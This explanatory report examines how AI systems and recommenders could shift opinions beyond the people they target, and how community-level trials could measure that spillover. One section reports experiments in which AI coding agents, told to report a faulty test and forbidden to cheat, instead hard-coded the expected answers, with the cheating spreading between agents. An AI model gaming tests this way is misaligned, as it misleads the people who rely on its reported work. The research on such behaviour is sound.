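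The estimates of direct effects are probably sound, because participants were scattered among millions of other people and few of them can have influenced anyone in the control group. The scattering also means the experiments could not have detected any spillover effect. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot estimate what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once. They expect the effect to be larger, because less polarised users also like and share less polarising posts.

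One of the 2020 experiments tested whether reshared posts, which are how a cascade spreads on Facebook, change the political attitudes of the people who see them. It kept these posts in people's feeds to a minimum during the election, and Stray and colleagues list it among the studies that found no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. The experiment did not test whether the same holds for a friend's advice in conversation.

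## Which assumptions of the independent cascade model fail for AI systems?

The independent cascade model describes word of mouth among people. It assumes that each person who is persuaded gets one independent chance to persuade each contact, and that nobody changes back. Nearly all of these assumptions fail for an AI system that interacts with millions of people. Some of the failures lead the model to understate how far the system could shift a population, and others lead it to overstate the shift.

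### One system behind every attempt

The model assumes that attempts to convert people succeed or fail independently, so whether Dev converts Ema does not change the probability that Ben converts Ana. This assumption is doubtful even among people, because a good argument tends to work in many conversations. It is more doubtful when the same AI system takes part in all of them. Suppose people ask one popular assistant about each claim they hear from a friend, and adopt the claim if and only if the assistant agrees with it. If the assistant gives everybody the same answer and agrees with one claim in ten, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, but all the attempts for a given claim succeed or fail together.

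This can help or hinder a cascade, depending on the network:

- In a chain of three links, independent attempts reach the last person with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. With full correlation, the second and third attempts always succeed if the first does, so the probability is 0.1, or 100 times as high.
- If two adopters each try to convert the same person, independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. With full correlation, the second attempt adds nothing and the probability is 0.1.

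Correlation also makes the choice of seeds less important. In the six-person network from the first section, where p is ½, full correlation means either all the links work or none do. Any one person chosen as the only seed then has a spread of 1 + 5 × ½ = 3.5, so Finn is as good a seed as Dev. Every pair has a spread of 4, less than the 4.53 that Ana and Ema produce when attempts are independent.

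Correlation between attempts makes the results vary more, even where the average stays the same. If a system targets 1,000 people and each adopts with probability 0.1, the expected number of adopters is 100 whether or not the attempts are correlated. If the attempts are independent, lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out, and the total almost always falls between 70 and 130. If they are fully correlated, they all succeed or fail together, so the system converts all 1,000 people with probability 0.1 and nobody otherwise.

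A slight correlation is enough to matter in a large population. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's results, the variance of the total for n people is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

For a million people with p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 300 if ρ = 0 and about 30,000 if ρ = 0.01.

A cascade can also pass its tipping point because p varies between claims, rising or falling for everybody at once. Suppose everybody has 20 contacts and p is 4% for every claim. The reproduction number R is then 0.76, and all cascades die out. Now suppose p is 2% for half of all claims and 6% for the other half, perhaps because the assistant supports some claims and questions others. The average is still 4%, so a planner who knew only the average would expect no large cascades. But R is 1.14 for the 6% claims, and one of them could reach about a quarter of the population.

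An operator might even choose how people's reactions are correlated. Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025), in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication*, give a theoretical example in which a company wants at least five of nine clients to adopt its software. The clients believe there is a one-in-three chance that the software is good, and they adopt if the company's report raises this to at least one half. If the software is good, the company recommends it to all of them. If it is bad, the company can do one of two things:

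- It can make a public recommendation half the time. At least five clients then adopt with probability ⅓ + ⅔ × ½ = ⅔.
- It can send private messages that recommend the software to a random five clients nine times out of ten, and to nobody otherwise. At least five then adopt with probability ⅓ + ⅔ × 0.9 = 14/15.

Either way, each client has the same ½ chance of receiving a recommendation for bad software. The company gains only because it never recommends bad software to more than the five clients it needs. Its advantage can shrink if clients compare messages, and disappears if all nine do so. But if the clients are arranged in a circle and each compares messages only with two others, a cleverer scheme restores the company's full 14/15 chance of success.

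An assistant talks to each user in private, so its operator could in principle coordinate messages like this. The persuasion experiments in the previous section mostly reported average effects, which do not show how strongly successes are correlated in practice. Personalised replies might weaken the correlation.

### A system that can try again tomorrow

In the model, a friend gets one chance to persuade someone, while a feed or assistant can try again with the same user every day. If each daily attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the system would convert 31% of its users within a year, and a model that allows only one attempt would greatly understate the risk.

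But attempts on the same person are correlated too. The daily 0.1% might mean that only one person in 1,000 is open to the argument, in which case a year of trying achieves no more than the first day. The evidence so far is closer to this case than to independent attempts. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who heard more than twice as many covert arguments did not shift further, and six months of altered feeds in the study by Stray and colleagues had only a small effect.

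The model also assumes that a failed attempt does no harm. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) tested a friendly form of influence on the discussion site Reddit. Fairly inexperienced users received awards from either an account that looked human or one that was openly a bot. A short message praised the user's logic, empathy or integrity, or said that the user had won a lottery. The study had 2,442 observations, including a control group that received nothing.

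Over the next 12 hours, no kind of award made users post more than the control group, and users who won a bot's lottery posted less. There was also little sign of spillover, although posts attracted more votes when a "human" had praised the user's integrity. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so both differences could be due to chance. An award is also a single gesture, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a conversation. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every contact from a machine has a small positive effect that adds up over time.

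### A network that changes during the campaign

The model assumes the network is fixed, but recommenders suggest new people to follow and determine which existing contacts a user hears from. A system can therefore change who influences whom without persuading anyone directly.

*Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2024) models this with a recommender that shows each person only people with similar opinions. In one version, each person repeatedly moves to the average opinion of everyone whose opinion is within a certain distance of their own, including themselves. Suppose three people hold opinions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit is 0.25. The first two see each other and settle at 0.3, while the third sees nobody else and stays at 0.7.

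Now suppose a system first nudges the middle person from 0.4 to 0.45. That person is then just close enough to be linked to both of the others, and within two steps all three hold an opinion of 0.45. The nudge of 0.05 moves the third person by 0.25 because it creates a new link. A similar nudge in the other direction could cut a link and stop influence from spreading.

Proma, Pate and colleagues looked for such an effect in 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election (*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, 2025).

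1. Participants rated how far they believed a political statement that was either true or false.
2. The control group then saw the answers of three other participants. The treatment group saw two, along with a message from a chatbot that gave accurate information in a style adapted to the reader.
3. Everyone could revise their rating, and then chose three of six accounts to follow. For the treatment group, one of the six was the chatbot.
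4. They repeated this for three rounds.

In the treatment group, 70.2% followed the chatbot at least once, and over half of those followed it in all three rounds. According to the paper's text, beliefs moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the chatbot and 0.1 without it. (The row labels in the paper's table of these results appear to be swapped.)

The treatment group also followed people whose beliefs were closer to the chatbot's. On a scale from 0 (fully accurate) to 4 (fully inaccurate), the people they followed scored 1.55 on average, compared with 2.02 for those the control group followed. Proma and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed whom participants chose to follow, but two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the effect.

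First, the other people in the treatment group had chatbots as well, so there were more accurate people to choose from. Second, the researchers left out the most accurate account that each participant followed, which was the chatbot for most of the treatment group but always a person for the control group. Suppose somebody in the control group follows three people who score 1, 2 and 3, where 1 is the most accurate. Leaving out the best gives an average of 2.5. Somebody who follows the chatbot and two of those three people at random would get 2 on average, even with no preference for accuracy. The high share who followed the chatbot itself is therefore stronger evidence that an AI system can add links to a network.

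An older experiment shows that people also accept a machine's suggestions outside a laboratory. In *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (2014), a bot sent users of a social network public messages that recommended new connections. Of the 361 users who made a connection in the next 36 hours, 52% followed the bot's suggestion. The success rate among everyone the bot contacted was lower, because this figure leaves out users who made no connection.

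New links do not always help an idea spread. *Do Recommender Systems Make Social Media More Susceptible to Misinformation Spreaders?* (Tommasel and Menczer, 2022) simulated six ways of recommending contacts to 20,154 Twitter users, with each new link replacing an old one. None of the six greatly increased the share of users who spread misinformation. Random recommendations introduced people to the most spreaders, yet spreaders almost disappeared. People in the simulation changed only when several of their contacts agreed, and random links scattered the spreaders too widely to reinforce one another. Assuming fixed links can therefore make the model either overestimate or underestimate spread.

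### Influence that reaches strangers

In the independent cascade model, influence passes only between people who share a link, but the earlier studies of film and music ratings showed that one user can also change what a recommender shows to strangers. Could a few users shift many others in this way?

*Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction* (Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, 2022) simulated 100 agents and a recommender that learned which opinions people engage with. Each simulation ran twice from the same starting point, once with a bot that never changed its opinion and once without. Only about two agents engaged with the bot at each step, but the bot shifted the opinions of virtually all the agents by 11 to 15 percentage points.

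Pescetelli and colleagues attribute much of this to the recommender, which learned when the bot was present that people were less put off by opinions unlike their own. But two engagements per step add up to about 180 over the 90 steps after the recommender started working, or nearly two per agent, and agents whom the bot had influenced could also influence others. The simulations compared runs with and without the bot, but none had the bot without the recommender, so they cannot show how much of the shift came through the recommender. They do show that counting direct contacts with a bot can miss most of its effect.

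*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) isolates the route through the recommender more clearly. It studies a recently proposed safety feature that uses the "Not Interested" button to limit how much unwanted material people see. The system removes the items it scores as riskiest, and tightens this filter until the average rate of complaints falls below a target. If the target is 2% and a coordinated 1% of users complain about everything, those users add one percentage point to the average, so the system has to keep everyone else's rate below about 1%.

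The attack works best when the group complains about items that the system considers safe, because the filter then has to remove many other items before it removes those. In simulations with data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, 1% of users acting together made other people's recommendations up to 20% worse on a standard measure of ranking quality. The system replaced the filtered videos with ones people had already watched, which made up as much as 80% of recommendations.

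This was the worst case, in which the group knew the system's risk scores. When the group targeted videos with many likes instead, the damage was much smaller. Setting a separate filter for each user also reduced the damage. The group could not suppress a chosen category of video more than others, so this attack makes a feed worse without steering people towards an opinion.

Timing also matters. In another simulation, from *Hijacking online reviews* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026), one malicious reviewer posted two ratings, one praising the worst of 50 products and one attacking the best. Later users tended to review products with high average ratings. The two false ratings distorted the results strongly when products had few honest reviews, but much less when they had many. A few users may therefore have most influence on a recommender when an item or topic is new.

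### A recommender that learned from a campaign

The best evidence from a live platform comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), which analysed an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The experiment involved a campaign that had the opposite of its intended effect.

1. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. It did this for a random 10% of users, between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m.
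2. The promotion stopped for each user as soon as one of the videos had appeared in their feed, so nobody received more than one promoted video.
3. During the campaign, use of the app at night was 14.75% higher in this group than in the control group.
4. Over the next eight weeks, the group's feeds still contained a larger share of games, anime and sport, which tend to appeal to people who like celebrity videos.

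Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity material to detect that they liked it. These users' responses to the sleep videos supplied the missing data, and the recommender adjusted their feeds. The message failed, but the campaign still changed behaviour because the recommender learned from it. The cascade model cannot represent this because it treats whatever carries the message as passive.

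The effect is surprisingly large. Only 18% of the promoted group received one of the videos, compared with 2% of the control group, so the result implies that one video, among about 400 recommendations a day, nearly doubled night use among people who saw it only because of the campaign. Luo and colleagues cannot fully rule out that the celebrities simply made people keener on the app, although viewing of live streams, which the campaign did not affect, stayed the same.

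The campaign may also have changed the feeds of people outside it, which is the effect that matters for a cascade. The recommender trains on data from all users, so it could have applied what it learned from the promoted group to everyone else. Luo and colleagues discuss this possibility but did not measure it. If it happened, their comparison understates the campaign's effect, because the control group would have shifted in the same direction.

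### When seeds are not scarce

Influence maximisation assumes a budget that covers only a few seeds, but a company with 100 million users can try to influence all of them at almost no extra cost. A shift of one percentage point would change the minds of a million people. That is roughly the effect estimated for covert arguments, though the estimate is uncertain. If the company instead changed the minds of 21% of 10,000 well-chosen users in open conversations, it would need a seed multiplier of 475 to reach as many people.

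The two routes can also combine. The million people who changed have friends, about 99% of whom would not have changed yet. With a multiplier of only 0.3, the million would influence almost 300,000 more people. Someone who looked only for carefully chosen seeds would miss both groups.

The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) similarly concludes that bots with little influence on individuals can have a large collective effect through persistence, strategic placement and numbers. It describes one way this could happen without changing anyone's mind. If bots make an opinion look common, people who disagree may stop speaking up, which makes the opinion look even more common. The cascade model counts only conversions, so it would not capture this effect.

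Seeds remain scarce for outsiders who must create their own accounts. In *People are Strange when you're a Stranger*, the social network's administrators suspended the bot shortly after the experiment and cancelled its messages. Reddit restricted two of the human-looking accounts that Oda and colleagues used, about six months after the awards began. The assumption of a small seed budget is therefore reasonable for a hostile group on somebody else's platform but misleading for the platform's owner.

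### Changes that fade

In the model, nobody gives up what they have adopted, so the number of adopters never falls. In experiments, however, effects have shrunk over time. Around 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In the experiment that Luo and colleagues analysed, the increase in night use fell from 13.8% in the week of the campaign to 3.6% eight weeks later. The simulated bot also shifted opinion far less when Pescetelli and colleagues removed it partway through.

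Fading partly cancels the advantage of repeated attempts. Suppose a system converts 1% of the remaining population every month. If nobody lapses, 11% have adopted after a year, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. If 60% of adopters lapse each month, the share levels off when gains and losses are equal, at

0.01/(0.01 + 0.6) ≈ 1.6%

When the system stops, most of that disappears within two months. The model therefore overstates lasting change, unless the system keeps renewing it.

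How much fading matters depends on what spreads and when it needs to have an effect. Someone who passes on a piece of news within an hour does so before their interest fades. A shift in opinion that lasts two weeks can still decide a vote held in the second week. New links may also outlast the opinions that created them, as when users of X kept following accounts the algorithm had introduced to them.

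### AI agents that copy one another

The standard examples involve only people, but AI agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them.

The agents had to solve programming problems in which one automatic test was faulty, so no correct solution could pass it. They were instructed to report such problems and forbidden to cheat, for example by writing code that simply returned the answer the test expected. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that could see a record of the team's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated once the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

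Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Some of this cheating didn't spread from the planted cheater. In the first round, about 21 of the 191 ordinary agents in a network (11%) cheated, but only six could see the planted cheater's work. At least 15 must therefore have cheated for other reasons. One may be the agents' shared situation, which can look like influence, as it can among friends who live near the same shop. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although nobody had shown them how.

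The clearest evidence of influence comes from experiments in which Vaid changed only the record. One accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6-terra, both OpenAI models. These activation probabilities are far higher than any found for a belief passed between people. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats it checked, but 34% of agents who saw a reviewed cheat still cheated.

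Agents built on the same model also share its weaknesses, so the correlation described earlier is extreme among them. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The cascade would probably not have started in a network made up entirely of this model, but if every agent ran a susceptible model, almost all of them could start cheating.

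The spread had limits even among susceptible agents. Warnings from the honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%, compared with 30% without warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In another experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. But when fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. An agent's "adoption" may therefore last only as long as the conversation or shared record containing it.

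These experiments show that a cascade can run through AI agents quickly and without human help. But no people took part, and copying a programming trick is different from adopting an opinion. Vaid did not test whether such a cascade would then spread to the people who use those agents.

### Where the model goes wrong, and what it still gets right

The table shows whether each assumption is likely to make the model overestimate or underestimate the risk from an AI system.

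| Assumption | What an AI system can do | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts succeed or fail independently | Affect every attempt in the same way | Understates long chains and extreme results, and overstates the benefit of several routes to one person |
| One attempt per link | Return to the same user every day | Understates the risk if attempts add up, but there is little evidence that they do |
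| Failed attempts do no harm | Annoy users or put them on their guard | Overstates |
| The network is fixed | Add links, remove them or choose which ones matter | Either direction |
| Influence travels only along links | Use one person's behaviour to decide what strangers see | Understates |
| Seeds are scarce | Reach all its users at once | Understates for the system's owner, but roughly right for outsiders |
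| Adoption is permanent | Cause changes that fade unless it renews them | Overstates |
| Everyone in the network is a person | Run many agents that copy one another | Understates for susceptible models, but not for resistant ones |

The errors apply to different kinds of campaign, so they do not simply cancel out. A platform that adjusts everyone's feed for months avoids the limits on seeds, attempts and links. A hostile group with a few dozen accounts faces most of those limits, and its effects fade.

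Some of the model's results still hold when the coin tosses are correlated. In the proof of diminishing returns, all the coins are tossed in advance, so they don't need to be independent. Greedy choice therefore keeps its 63% guarantee, as long as the planner's simulations include the correlation and the model's other assumptions hold.

The split between the direct effect and the multiplier is still useful, and the tipping point is still at R = 1, provided that R counts every route of influence. If each converted user's videos lead a recommender to convert an average of 1.2 strangers, the cascade can keep growing even if none of the users' friends respond.

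## Which measurements would show that a deployed system is shifting people it never targeted?

The most direct evidence would come from a randomised trial on whole communities. The system targets a few people in some communities and nobody in others, and researchers compare the untargeted people across the two groups. This comparison does not depend on the independent cascade model or any other account of how influence spreads. But the trial has to be very large. With 200 communities of 1,000 people, researchers could detect a shift of about 1.7 percentage points in a community caused by targeting a few people, but would miss the smaller shifts that ordinary word of mouth produces. Cheaper tests can show whether a system treats influential or vulnerable users differently, but not whether the people around them change.

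### The quantities to estimate

Suppose a company lets its system target a random share s of the people in some communities, and nobody in the others. Some months later, researchers record how many people have adopted in three groups:

- A is the share of adopters among the people the system targeted.
- B is the share among untargeted people in the same communities.
- C is the share in communities where the system targeted nobody.

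The main effects are differences between these shares:

direct effect = A − B

spillover effect = B − C

total effect = A − C

*Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) also defines an overall effect, the change in a whole community's average. It equals s times the direct effect, plus the spillover effect.

A cash transfer programme in Kenya, one of their examples, shows how much these effects can differ. Researchers gave about $400 to a random half of the households in some villages. Three years later, recipients were consuming $235 worth of goods a month, their neighbours $188, and households in other villages $217. The direct effect is $47 and the spillover effect is −$29, which leaves a total effect of $18. Average consumption in the villages with the programme was $6 lower than in the other villages. Comparing recipients only with their neighbours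 would count the neighbours' loss as part of the recipients' gain.

The seed multiplier is the number of extra adopters among untargeted people, divided by the number among targeted people:

m = (1 − s) × (B − C) / (s × (A − B))

Aronow and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nickerson in which canvassers in Denver and Minneapolis visited households with two registered voters and urged whoever opened the door either to vote or, as a placebo, to recycle. The appeal to vote raised turnout by 9.8 percentage points among the people who opened the door, and by about 6 points among their housemates. With one targeted and one untargeted person in each household, the multiplier is 6/9.8, or about 0.6.

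This formula treats all the spillover as coming from converted seeds. But a housemate may have voted after hearing about the canvasser's visit, even if the person who opened the door did not vote. A user could likewise repeat a chatbot's argument without believing it. Separating these routes requires assumptions that randomisation cannot guarantee. The multiplier is also unreliable when the direct effect, its denominator, is close to zero, because a small error in that effect then changes the result greatly.

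Finally, the concentration of influence is the share of the total change that passes through the top 1% of users. If the system raises user i's probability of adopting by dᵢ, and user i would bring in mᵢ others on adopting, then

concentration = (sum of dᵢ × (1 + mᵢ) over the top 1%) / (sum of dᵢ × (1 + mᵢ) over all users)

If all users matter equally, the concentration is 1%. But a system might have a million users, with d at 5 percentage points and m at 10 for 10,000 of them, and d at 1 point and m at 0.3 for the rest. The 10,000 would then account for 5,500 of about 18,400 adopters, so the concentration would be 30%.

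Nobody can measure dᵢ or mᵢ for one person, because the same person cannot be both targeted and left alone. But a company could rank users by predicted influence, then run the system for everyone in some communities, for everyone except the top 1% in others, and for nobody in the rest. The concentration is the fraction of the overall effect that is lost when the top 1% are left out. The ranking has to come from earlier data, because some of the people who look most influential in the trial's own data will do so only by chance. An imperfect ranking makes the estimate too low.

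### Why an ordinary A/B test misses spillover

Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares them with users who keep the old one. This works only if one user's version doesn't affect other users.

Suppose 20% of people would adopt some behaviour anyway. A new version of an assistant raises a user's own probability of adopting it by 1 percentage point. Friends' influence raises that probability by up to 6 more points, in proportion to the share of the user's friends who have the new version. If a random half of users get it, 24% of them adopt the behaviour, compared with 23% of the control group. The test shows a gain of 1 point, although a full launch would produce a gain of 7. Spillover raises adoption by 3 points in both groups, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

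The control group can also change through the recommender. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes an experiment in which control users began to watch more recently published content, although their algorithm had not changed. The two algorithms were learning from shared data. In their short-video experiment, Luo and colleagues point to a second route, in which a video's score can rise for everyone if treated users engage with it. Keeping the two groups' data apart would prevent this, but each algorithm would then have less to learn from. According to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025), a test on a small share of users can also fail to trigger effects that appear only at scale, such as a post going viral.

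*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a Facebook A/B test that missed a real effect. The company was testing a new reply screen for Stories that hid the emojis behind a button, and viewers who had it sent 24% fewer emoji replies. The people who post Stories should therefore have received fewer, but the A/B test found no detectable change (+0.7%, ±2.4 points), because posters in both groups had viewers in both groups. When Facebook assigned whole clusters of users who interacted with one another to the same screen, emoji replies received fell by 6.4% (±0.9 points).

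Interference can also make an effect look too large. Facebook promoted job adverts that had no applications yet, and an A/B test suggested that this raised applications to such jobs by 72%. Assigning whole commuting areas to treatment or control, instead of individual users, gave an estimate of 50%. In the A/B test, treated users had often applied to a job before control users did, so the control users' applications no longer counted as applications to a job that had none.

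### Randomising whole communities

The remedy in both Facebook cases was to keep people who influence each other in the same group. Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) developed this approach for online networks in *Graph Cluster Randomization*. Experimenters use an algorithm to divide the network into tightly linked clusters, then randomly choose which clusters get the new version. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) reports that LinkedIn has also used cluster methods. An assistant provider has no friend list to divide, but it could randomise by town or workplace.

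The method assumes that no influence crosses between communities, which is rarely true. *Cluster-Randomized Trials with Cross-Cluster Interference* (2023) gives the example of disease trials in which mosquitoes fly between treated and untreated households.

Suppose a fraction q of each person's contacts are in their own community, and spillover is proportional to the share of a person's contacts who have the new version. If a fraction f of the other communities have it, that share is q + (1 − q) × f in a treated community and (1 − q) × f in a control community. The difference is q for any value of f, so comparing communities recovers only a fraction q of the spillover.

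In the Stories experiment, only about 40% of links were inside clusters. Every reply has a sender and a recipient, so a full launch would presumably have cut replies received by close to 24%. The drop measured in the cluster trial was about a quarter of that.

Larger clusters contain more of the links between users but leave fewer clusters to compare. Putting all users in a single cluster would prevent leaks but leave no control group. When Karrer and colleagues divided a network of about 2 billion nodes, clusters of very unequal size kept far more links inside than equal ones, with similar precision. Cluster trials are still much less precise than A/B tests. In the jobs experiment, the margin of error was 18 percentage points with commuting areas and 5 with individual users.

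Facebook normally runs both kinds of trial side by side. If nobody influences anybody else, their results should differ only by chance, so a clear difference is evidence of spillover. But if everyone in a treated community gets the new version, no untargeted people are left there, so the trial cannot separate spillover from the direct effect.

### Varying how many people the system targets, and which ones

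A two-stage trial makes that separation. Researchers first randomly assign each community a share of people to treat, then randomly choose which members to treat. They measure the spillover effect by comparing untreated people across communities with different shares. According to *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026), researchers have used such designs to study cash transfers, school vouchers, help finding jobs, and loans.

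*Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (Jiang, Imai and Malani, 2020) illustrates the method with a trial of hospital insurance in 436 Indian villages. The researchers offered the insurance to 50%, 70% or 90% of the households in each village. These shares suit a government planning a broad programme, but a test for seeding would need much lower ones, such as 0, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Testing several shares also helps to reveal a tipping point.

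One trial that included very light seeding found little spillover. Before a 2009 special election in Chicago, Sinclair, McConnell and Green sent letters that revealed whether someone in the household had voted in the past. In an experiment with about 70,000 people, they wrote to every household in some neighbourhoods, half in others, one in others and none in the rest. Aronow and colleagues report that the letters raised turnout among recipients, with some sign of influence within households but none between them.

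Two-stage designs assume that communities do not influence each other. If they do, some lightly treated communities will have heavily treated neighbours, which makes the contrast between them less clear. In simulations where neighbouring groups influenced each other, Aronow and colleagues found that estimates of all four effects were biased.

The usual analysis also assumes that a person's outcome depends on how many others in the community are treated, not which ones. That may be reasonable for insurance, but here it would rule out the effect being studied, because targeting by network position matters only if some seeds influence more people than others. A trial of seeding therefore has to vary how the system chooses people as well as how many it chooses, as the large Honduras trial did with random and nominated households. Researchers could compare random seeds with the people the system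 would have picked on its own.

### Counting each person's treated contacts

If researchers know the network, they can use exposure mapping, which groups people by their own treatment and that of their contacts. The simplest version has four groups, based on whether a person is treated and whether they have a treated contact. Comparing untreated people who have a treated contact with untreated people who don't gives the spillover effect. A finer version counts each person's treated contacts, which could show whether people need reinforcement from several contacts to shift.

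Comparing these groups directly would be misleading, even if treatment is assigned at random, because people with more contacts are more likely to be exposed. When 1% of people are treated, someone with ten contacts has about a 10% chance of having a treated contact, while someone with 500 has a 99% chance. Researchers correct for this by weighting each person by 1 divided by the probability of their exposure, which they can calculate because they know how they assigned the treatment. But the correction fails for someone with so many contacts that at least one is always treated, since there are no similar unexposed people to compare them with. The analysis may therefore exclude the best-connected users, who matter most here.

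Exposure mapping works without separate communities, but it needs an accurate list of links and a correct assumption about how far influence travels. Aronow and colleagues tested the second requirement by simulating 400 people, 10% of whom were treated. When influence passed only between direct contacts, an analysis that ignored spillover put the effect of treating everyone 40% too low. When influence also reached contacts of contacts, counting only direct contacts made the estimate 9% too low. Allowing for influence over longer distances reduced the bias but made the estimates vary more.

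Missing links cause a similar error. If two people are friends only offline, researchers may class one as unexposed even though the other has been influencing them. The comparison group then includes people who have already changed, so the estimated spillover is too small. This could be a serious problem for an assistant, because its provider sees few of its users' relationships.

In the best-known use of contacts' data on a platform, Bond and colleagues showed 61 million Facebook users messages about voting on the day of the 2010 US congressional election. They checked about 10% of users against public voting records. A message with pictures of friends who had voted raised turnout, and it also seemed to affect the close friends of those who saw it, but not more distant ones. Aronow and colleagues note that this analysis of spillover didn't properly account for direct effects. A follow-up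 by Jones and colleagues in 2012 corrected the problem and again found spillover from a banner that encouraged people to vote. These experiments show that a platform can measure how a change to its feed affects its users' friends offline, though they tested a fixed message shown to almost everyone, not an AI system picking out a few users.

### Holdout communities

A company that has launched a system can still keep it, or just its targeting, out of some randomly chosen communities for a year or more. Such holdouts can reveal slow changes that a two-week trial would miss, and can also show what happens after the system stops. If the direct effect fades and the gap between communities closes, the cascade has died out. If the gap keeps growing, people or the recommender must still be driving the change.

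Holdouts, like other community trials, rely on little influence leaking between communities, and this becomes less likely over time. People move house, make friends elsewhere and see posts from users outside the holdout. Karrer and colleagues note that clusters become outdated as new users join and patterns of interaction change. If the holdout communities gradually pick up the new behaviour from outside, the gap between them and the exposed communities shrinks even as the system's influence grows. A small gap after a year could therefore mean either that the system has little effect or that its effect has spread to the holdouts too.

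### What a large trial could detect

Suppose a trial has 200 communities of 1,000 people each. The system targets ten people in each of 100 communities and nobody in the other 100. In every community, 20% of people would adopt anyway. People in the same community resemble one another slightly, with a correlation of 0.01 between any two of them (the intracluster correlation).

1. If people were independent, the share of adopters in a community would have a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points.
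2. The correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The standard deviation rises to 4.2 points.
3. The difference between the averages of two sets of 100 communities has a standard error of 4.2 × √(2/100), or about 0.59 points.
4. To have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.7 points.

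The trial could therefore reliably detect a spillover of about 16 or more extra adopters among the 990 untargeted people in each community. The multiplier needed to produce a spillover of 16 depends on how many of the ten seeds the system converts. The first two rows of the table use the direct effects of covert argument and of an open conversation from the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues. The last row assumes that the system converts every seed who would not have adopted anyway. The last column gives the trial size needed to detect a multiplier of 1.6, the highest estimate from the Mumbai salt trial.

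| Direct effect | Converted seeds per community | Smallest detectable multiplier | Communities per arm to detect a multiplier of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1 | about 160 | about 1 million |
| 21 points | 2.1 | about 8 | about 2,400 |
| 80 points | 8 | about 2 | about 160 |

Measuring ordinary word of mouth would require about a billion people in each arm if the direct effect were 1 point, or 2.4 million if it were 21 points. The smaller experiment is feasible for a large platform but not for most outside researchers.

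Surveying more people in each community hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number, the smallest detectable spillover would be 1.6 points, because the differences between communities would remain. Adding communities helps more, but halving the detectable effect takes four times as many. Adjusting the results for people's behaviour before the trial requires no extra communities. Karrer and colleagues report that this can cut the standard error by over 30% in trials on commuting areas, which would lower the detectable spillover here to about 1.2 points. Influence that leaks between communities makes spillover harder to detect. If only 40% of influence stayed inside communities, the true spillover would have to be about 4.2 points to be detectable.

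If the trial's estimate were exactly zero and there were no leaks, the 95% confidence interval would reach 1.2 points in each direction. That would rule out ten seeds bringing in more than about 12 others in an average community, so it would be good evidence against a few seeds shifting a large part of the population. But it would not show that the multiplier is small. With a direct effect of 1 point, a multiplier of 100 would still be possible, and so would any ordinary amount of word of mouth.

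A multiplier of 8 corresponds to a reproduction number of about 0.89 if the seeds are typical adopters. Even with a direct effect of 21 points, the trial would detect only cascades near or past the tipping point.

A rare, very large cascade can also leave the average almost unchanged. If seeding had no effect in 99 communities and shifted the hundredth by 50 points, the average would rise by 0.5 points, too little to detect. But that one community would be about 12 standard deviations from normal. Researchers should look at the most extreme communities as well as the average, and repeat the seeding there to check whether a local event caused the shift.

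### Does the system treat some people differently?

Researchers can test whether a system singles people out even if they have no data on spillover. They create pairs of accounts that are identical except for one trait, give both the same inputs, and compare what the system shows or tells each account.

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used this method to check whether TikTok was following EU rules on advertising to minors. In December 2025, pairs of automated accounts used the app at the same time for an hour a day. One account in each pair was aged 16–17 and the other 20–21. Both watched, liked and saved videos on the same assigned interest, so age was the intended difference between them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) also separates users' traits from their behaviour, with test accounts run by AI agents.

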